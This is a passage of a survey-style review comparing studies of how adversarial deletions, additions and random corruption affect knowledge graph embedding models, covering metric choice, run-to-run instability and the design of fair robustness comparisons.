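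Pooling several models may have produced better candidates, but the two procedures also selected candidates differently. With a single model, the researchers drew recorded facts at random and took the best new tail for each, even if the model had little confidence in it. With the ensemble, they compared all the candidates with one another and added those with the highest average ranks, which would favour missing reverses more strongly. Counting the test facts among the additions would show how much those facts contributed.

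### Redundancy as an explanation

Memariani and colleagues use redundancy to explain why a model can do without facts it has learned well. Suppose a graph records that Anna is French, was born in Lyon, lives in Lyon and votes in French elections. A model will score her nationality highly because the other facts support it, and for the same reason it will lose little if that fact is deleted. If nothing else in the graph is related to Emil's interest in fencing, the model may never learn that fact well, so deleting it will also have little effect on the model's rankings. The most influential facts would be those in between, which the model has learned and relies on but can't easily recover from other evidence.

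*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami and Saeef, 2020) reports that most facts in the older benchmarks FB15k and WN18 belong to reversed or duplicate relations. Deleting one such fact often leaves a near copy in place. In the newer FB15k-237 and WN18RR, facts can still support each other through longer paths.

Rossi and colleagues developed a measure of this support, which estimates how much the paths between a fact's head and tail help a model predict it. Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan (2024) summarise the results in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. Across 16 models and five graphs, better-supported facts were easier to predict in almost all cases. This backs the first half of the explanation, that support produces high scores. Researchers could test the second half by deleting facts with similar scores but different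 amounts of path support and comparing the harm. Neither 2026 study did so, and Memariani and colleagues acknowledge that a proper account of redundancy needs a separate analysis.

A fact's importance to average accuracy also depends on how many test questions it affects, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Deleting a rare entity's only useful fact might lower the reciprocal rank of one test answer by 0.5. Deleting a fact about a common entity might lower 50 answers by 0.02 each, for a total of 1.0. The second deletion lowers the MRR twice as much, even though each of the 50 answers has plenty of other support. Such differences are likely in practice. Sardina and colleagues report that in both FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a few entities appear in far more facts than the rest and are over-represented in the test sets.

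### Does density decide which facts matter?

A poorly learned fact has little influence in a dense graph, where many other facts constrain each entity's vector. In a sparse graph, it may be one of the few facts about its entity, so replacing it moves the entity's vector much further, as in the simplified version of TransE. Memariani and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why low-scoring facts mattered more on NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR.

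Part of their explanation is that both entities and relations occur in fewer facts on the sparse graphs. This is true of entities, but their own figures contradict it for relations. The sparse graphs WN18RR and NELL-995-h100 have 8,455 and 1,345 facts per relation, compared with 1,309 for FB15k-237, 427 for Kinship and 142 for UMLS. If poorly constrained vectors are the cause, they must be entity vectors.

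Density is also a poor guide to total damage. In the second study, UMLS had the largest median drop from deletions, although its entities appear in nearly 97 facts on average. NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR have almost the same density, but their median drops were 11.8% and 19.8%. The score study had only two sparse graphs, which also differ from the dense ones in subject, size and relation types. It therefore can't show that density caused the shift towards low-scoring facts.

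Reversed facts are another possible explanation for the WN18RR result. If a test fact is the reverse of a training fact, the training graph contains only one direction of the pair. DistMult gives both directions the same score. Training raises that score twice if the graph contains both directions, but if it contains only one, training may treat the other as false and lower the score again. The training facts that best predict the test answers would then have lower scores than other symmetric facts, so corrupting the lower-scoring groups would do unusual harm. This would not explain the result for NELL-995-h100 unless it contains similar pairs. Counting how many training facts in each of the ten score groups have their reverse in the test set would test this explanation on both graphs.

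## Why studies disagree about which models are most robust

Studies of adversarial edits find different models to be the most robust, partly because they tested different models, attacks and graphs. The table lists nine studies that each compared several models.

| Study | Models | Graphs | Edits | Budget | Attacker's access | Metric | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | TransE, TransR, RESCAL | FB15k, WN18 | Deletions, additions | 1–4 deletions or 6–8 additions per target | Full model | MRR on targets | None reported |
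| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | DistMult, ConvE | YAGO3-10, WN18 | Additions | 1 per target | Full model | Hits@1 | None reported |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, TransE | WN18RR, FB15k-237 | Deletions, additions | 1 per target | Full model | MRR on targets | None reported |
| *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, TransE | WN18RR, FB15k-237, WN18 | Additions | 2 or 4 per target | Full model | MRR on targets | None reported |
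| Betz and colleagues | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE | WN18RR, FB15k-237 | Deletions, additions | 1 per target | Training graph | MRR on targets | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, R-GCN, CompGCN, RNNLogic, NCRL | WN18RR, FB15k-237 | Deletions, additions | 5–25% of the graph | Training graph | MRR, Hits@10 | None reported |
| Kapoor and colleagues | DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, MuRE, Keci | Five | Random corruption | 1–64% of each batch | Training process | MRR | 5 |
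| Faralli and colleagues | Ten embedding models | WN18RR, FB15k-237, CoDEx Small | Random additions | 10–30% | None needed | Hits@10 | None reported |
| Memariani and colleagues, score study | Eight embedding models | Five | Replacements | 2–6% | Scores | MRR | 6 |

The next table gives the smallest and largest relative drops in some of the main tests. The drops come from each study's own edits. Where a study had several versions, the table uses the one that harmed each model most. It omits Kapoor and colleagues because they plotted their scores without ranking the models.

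| Study | Test | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WN18, deletions | TransE, 72% | RESCAL, 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | WN18, additions | RESCAL, 27% | TransR, 50% |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | YAGO3-10, additions | ConvE, 23% | DistMult, 27% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | WN18RR, deletions | TransE, 44% | ConvE, 83% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | WN18RR, additions | DistMult, 11% | TransE, 23% |
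| *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* | FB15k-237, additions | TransE, 16% | DistMult, 25% |
| Betz and colleagues | WN18RR, deletions | ComplEx, 72% | ConvE, 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues | WN18RR, 10% deletions | NCRL, 0% | RNNLogic, 31% |
| Zhao and colleagues | WN18RR, 10% additions | R-GCN, 0% | NCRL, 28% |
| Zhao and colleagues | FB15k-237, 10% additions | CompGCN, 1% | TransE, 12% |
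| Faralli and colleagues | FB15k-237, 30% additions | DistMult, 2% | ComplEx, 53% |
| Memariani and colleagues | FB15k-237, 6% replacements | RotatE, 5% | DistMult, 12% |
| Memariani and colleagues | WN18RR, 6% replacements | Keci, 13% | DualE, 45% |

(The drops for Zhao and colleagues are in Hits@10.)

Across studies, deletions usually did more harm than additions, and chosen edits usually outperformed random ones by a wider margin on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. Li and colleagues attacked the same four models as Bhardwaj and colleagues and found the same ones most and least robust on WN18RR, for both deletions and additions. This agreement is useful support because Li and colleagues used the same targets for all four models, though the shared set was probably small, since TransE ranks few WN18RR facts first.

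Some models are the most robust in one test and the least robust in another. On FB15k-237, DistMult lost the least performance when Faralli and colleagues added random facts, but the most when attackers exploited relation patterns or chose facts by score. When facts were added to the same graph, TransE lost the most in one study and the least in another.

### One graph, one budget and five attacks

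The robustness ranking of models can change even within one study. Zhao and colleagues tried five ways of adding false facts to WN18RR at a 10% budget. The table gives each model's relative drop in MRR, in per cent.

| Model | Random | TransE's vectors | TransE's gradients | Composition | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 8 | 8 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| DistMult | −1 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 38 |
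| ComplEx | 2 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 26 |
| R-GCN | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| CompGCN | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| RNNLogic | 5 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| NCRL | 9 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 21 |

The most vulnerable model is NCRL, TransE, ComplEx or DistMult, depending on the attack. Researchers who tested only the gradient attack would conclude that DistMult is much more robust than TransE, while those who tested only the composition attack would conclude the opposite.

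The gradient attack had an advantage against TransE because it used TransE's gradients. But access to a model's vectors doesn't guarantee an effective attack on it. The composition attack also used TransE to choose its edits, and TransE's performance didn't drop.

R-GCN and CompGCN lost no more than 6% under any of the five attacks. This is better evidence that they resist false facts than the result for altered rules alone, although none of the attacks was designed for graph-neural models.

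### Where the correct answers moved

The choice of metric can also reverse the models' robustness ranking. The table gives the drops in score caused by altered rules on WN18RR, both in points on a 0–100 scale and relative to the original score.

| Model | MRR before | MRR after | Points lost | Relative drop | Hits@10 points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 20.20 | 15.36 | 4.84 | 24% | 6.73 | 13% |
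| DistMult | 39.31 | 24.43 | 14.88 | 38% | 5.29 | 10% |
| ComplEx | 44.86 | 33.32 | 11.54 | 26% | 3.41 | 6% |
| R-GCN | 37.45 | 37.59 | −0.14 | 0% | −0.20 | 0% |
| CompGCN | 46.39 | 45.77 | 0.62 | 1% | 0.94 | 2% |
| RNNLogic | 46.44 | 39.39 | 7.05 | 15% | 9.76 | 19% |
| NCRL | 23.45 | 18.57 | 4.88 | 21% | 17.26 | 28% |

DistMult looks more robust than TransE by Hits@10 but less robust by MRR. Most of DistMult's drop in MRR probably came from correct answers that fell a few places but stayed in the top ten.

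A rough calculation supports this. Suppose no correct answers moved into the top ten, so 5.29% of them dropped out. Even if all of these fell from first place to last, they would account for only 5.29 points of the lost MRR. Answers already outside the top ten had reciprocal ranks of at most 1/11, so they could account for at most another 4.28 points. The remaining 5.3 points must come from answers that stayed in the top ten. The true amount is probably much larger, since both limits assume extreme falls. A fall from first place to third for 22% of the correct answers would explain the whole loss in MRR without changing Hits@10.

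Of the WN18RR test facts that TransE ranked in the top ten, it ranked only 2.45% first, according to Zhao and colleagues, so it had few first places to lose. A fall from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank three times as much as a fall from second to third.

NCRL shows the opposite pattern, losing a lot in Hits@10 but little in MRR. If the answers that left the top ten account for all of its lost MRR, their reciprocal ranks fell by an average of only 0.28, so most of them can't have ranked first. An answer that falls from eighth place to fifteenth drops out of Hits@10 but loses only 0.06 in reciprocal rank. The generous treatment of ties would also produce small falls of this kind.

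The better metric depends on how people use the predictions. Hits@10 suits someone who checks ten candidates by hand, but if software automatically adds the top answer to the graph, the accuracy of that answer matters most.

### Relative and absolute drops

In the same test, the attack lowered TransE's MRR by 4.84 points and RNNLogic's by 7.05. TransE still lost a larger share of its MRR, 24% compared with 15%, because it started at only 20.20. Even after the attack, RNNLogic's MRR was almost twice TransE's clean score.

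The symmetry attack in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* shows the same problem. On WN18RR, it cut DistMult's and TransE's MRR by similar shares, but DistMult's absolute drop, 0.33, was nearly three times TransE's 0.12. The relative drop measures what share of its performance a model loses, while the absolute drop measures how much worse its answers become. Readers need the model's MRR before the attack to interpret either drop.

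Choosing only targets that rank first avoids this problem but can make the targets unrepresentative. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues on WN18RR, TransE had 15 targets, about 0.5% of the 2,924 usable test facts, whereas DistMult ranked 1,109 of those facts first.

### The same model with different training

Two studies can use the same scoring formula and still test different models. On FB15k-237, DistMult's clean MRR was 0.254 in Zhao and colleagues' study, 0.312 in Méroué and colleagues' and 0.34 in Bhardwaj and colleagues'. When Zhao and colleagues used a rule-based attack to delete a tenth of the graph, their DistMult's MRR fell by only 0.024, so differences in training affected the score more than the attack did.

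Vector length also differs between the studies. Kapoor and colleagues used vectors of length 32, while Bhardwaj and colleagues usually used 200. Longer vectors give a model more room to memorise individual facts, including false ones, so the same edits could affect a model differently at the two lengths.

### How much a model changes without any edits

Méroué and colleagues measured how much models change when retrained on the same graph. They tested TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, R-GCN and a transformer on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx Small. For each model and graph, they tried up to 18 combinations of vector length and learning rate, then trained the model five times with the best combination, using different random seeds.

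The MRR usually changed little. Its standard deviation was 0.003 or less in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and graph. (R-GCN needed too much memory to train on FB15k-237.)

The predictions changed much more. Two runs of RotatE shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten candidates on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. TransE was the most stable, with nearly eight shared. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs agreed on the top candidate about 60% of the time or less.

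Comparing all five runs at once gave similar results. For nearly a quarter of RotatE's questions on FB15k-237, no entity was in the top ten in all five runs. Only 54 of the 40,932 questions had the same ten candidates in every run.

The vectors were also unstable between runs. Two runs can produce the same arrangement of vectors, only rotated or shifted, so Méroué and colleagues compared each entity's ten nearest neighbours instead of the vectors. Two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 shared an average of 5.6 of the ten neighbours per entity.

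Most of these changes don't show up in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) because it depends only on the rank of the correct answer, and gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When the researchers checked only whether the correct answer was in the top ten, the runs mostly gave the same result.

Stability between runs and robustness to edits are different properties. TransE gave the most consistent predictions between runs, but false facts often harm it. RotatE's predictions varied widely between runs, but its MRR fell the least on four of the five graphs that Memariani and colleagues attacked at the 6% budget.

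### Separating the sources of randomness

Méroué and colleagues also varied four sources of chance in training, one at a time: the vectors' starting values, the order of the training facts, the choice of false examples, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the model in each batch. Varying any one of them changed the predictions about as much as varying all four together.

They then fixed all the seeds and trained the models on five types of graphics card. The predictions changed by a similar amount.

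Reusing a seed doesn't isolate the effect of an edit, because adding or deleting one triple can change the order of the facts and the false examples for the rest of training, which is enough to change the predictions. Pairing clean and edited runs by seed, as Memariani and colleagues did in their significance tests, may therefore remove little of the noise. Hardware may also have affected the results of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who used a shared cluster with three types of graphics card.

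Méroué and colleagues found that better tuning did not reliably make models more stable. The worst settings produced the least stable models, but the best settings produced models no more stable than those from middling settings.

Voting helped only partly. The researchers divided 25 trained versions of each model into five groups and combined the rankings within each group. They tried Borda voting, which gives each candidate points according to its rank, and range voting, which Sharma and colleagues describe as adding up rescaled scores. Voting made the top ten more consistent for every model, but the combined models still disagreed. Voting also requires training several models instead of one, and it does not stabilise the vectors.

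### How large a drop must be

These standard deviations give a rough minimum for a drop that can be credited to an edit. If the MRR has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between one clean run and one edited run has a standard deviation of √2 *s* when the edit has no effect. A convincing drop should be larger than about

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8s$$

because retraining alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The table gives the mean MRR, its standard deviation and the resulting minimum relative drop.

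| Model | WN18RR | Minimum | FB15k-237 | Minimum | CoDEx Small | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.194 ± 0.002 | 3% | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.348 ± 0.001 | 1% |
| RotatE | 0.326 ± 0.039 | 33% | 0.288 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.359 ± 0.003 | 2% |
| DistMult | 0.422 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.312 ± 0.002 | 2% | 0.413 ± 0.003 | 2% |
| ComplEx | 0.435 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.315 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.396 ± 0.002 | 1% |
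| ConvE | 0.410 ± 0.003 | 2% | 0.324 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.434 ± 0.003 | 2% |
| R-GCN | 0.415 ± 0.001 | 1% | – | – | 0.350 ± 0.017 | 13% |
| Transformer | 0.269 ± 0.010 | 10% | 0.295 ± 0.001 | 1% | 0.360 ± 0.006 | 5% |

For most models, a drop of 1% to 3% in a single run is enough to distinguish it from chance, but for RotatE on WN18RR, even a 30% drop could be due to chance. Running each version five times would reduce the smallest distinguishable drop by about half, to 17% for RotatE on WN18RR. All these figures are approximate, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

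If the models Zhao and colleagues tested were similarly stable, the drops of 24% for TransE and 38% for DistMult were far too large to be noise. Their results for deletions on FB15k-237 are less convincing. Rule-based deletions lowered the MRR by 0.09 points more than random ones for TransE, 0.17 for ComplEx and 0.43 for DistMult. These differences are smaller than the minimums needed to distinguish them from noise, which are about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 points respectively, so the MRR gives no good evidence that the rules chose more harmful deletions for these three models.

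RotatE's 14.6% drop on WN18RR in the tests by Memariani and colleagues is also uncertain. If RotatE was as unstable there, the smallest drop that six runs of each version could distinguish from random variation would be about 15%.

These minimums apply to the MRR over a whole test set. Studies with 100 selected targets need their own baseline, such as the one Betz and colleagues obtained by retraining on the unchanged graph. Méroué and colleagues tested no rule-based models, so their results give no minimum for RNNLogic or NCRL.

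### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give every model the same amount of tuning on the clean graph. After the edits, researchers would retrain each model with its original settings, then repeat the tuning on the edited graph. The difference between the two results would show how much of the damage retuning could undo.

Researchers should test every model on the same questions, give tied answers their average rank, and filter out the same candidates before and after the edits. They should report MRR, Hits@1 and Hits@10 for both the clean and edited graphs. They should also compare the top ten candidates before and after the edits, using the overlap between two clean runs as a baseline. This could reveal edits that change many predictions without changing the average accuracy.

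The number of runs should depend on how stable the models are. If two models each have a standard deviation of 1% of their MRR, about eight runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points between their relative drops. Comparing RotatE on WN18RR with a very stable model would take about 23 runs to detect a difference of ten points.

The edits should include random ones, drawn afresh for each run, and several attacks that use the same edits against every model. These shared attacks show what might happen when an attacker doesn't know which model will learn from the graph. Each model should also face attacks designed for it:

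- For an embedding model, the attack could use the model's own gradients.
- For a graph-neural model, it should also account for how an edit changes the vectors of nearby entities.
- For a rule-based model, it should target the rules that the model itself learned and the way it combines them.

Researchers should try the same number of attacks on each model, since trying more makes it easier to find a damaging one. They should choose the most damaging attack using some of the runs and measure its effect using others.

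Sharma and colleagues note that the field lacks standard benchmarks for stability when facts are missing. A fair comparison would take a lot of computation, but recent studies have been about as large. Testing seven models on three graphs, with five attacks, two kinds of edit, three budgets and eight runs per combination, would require 5,040 edited runs and 168 clean ones, before any tuning. *Mind The Margins* had a similar total.
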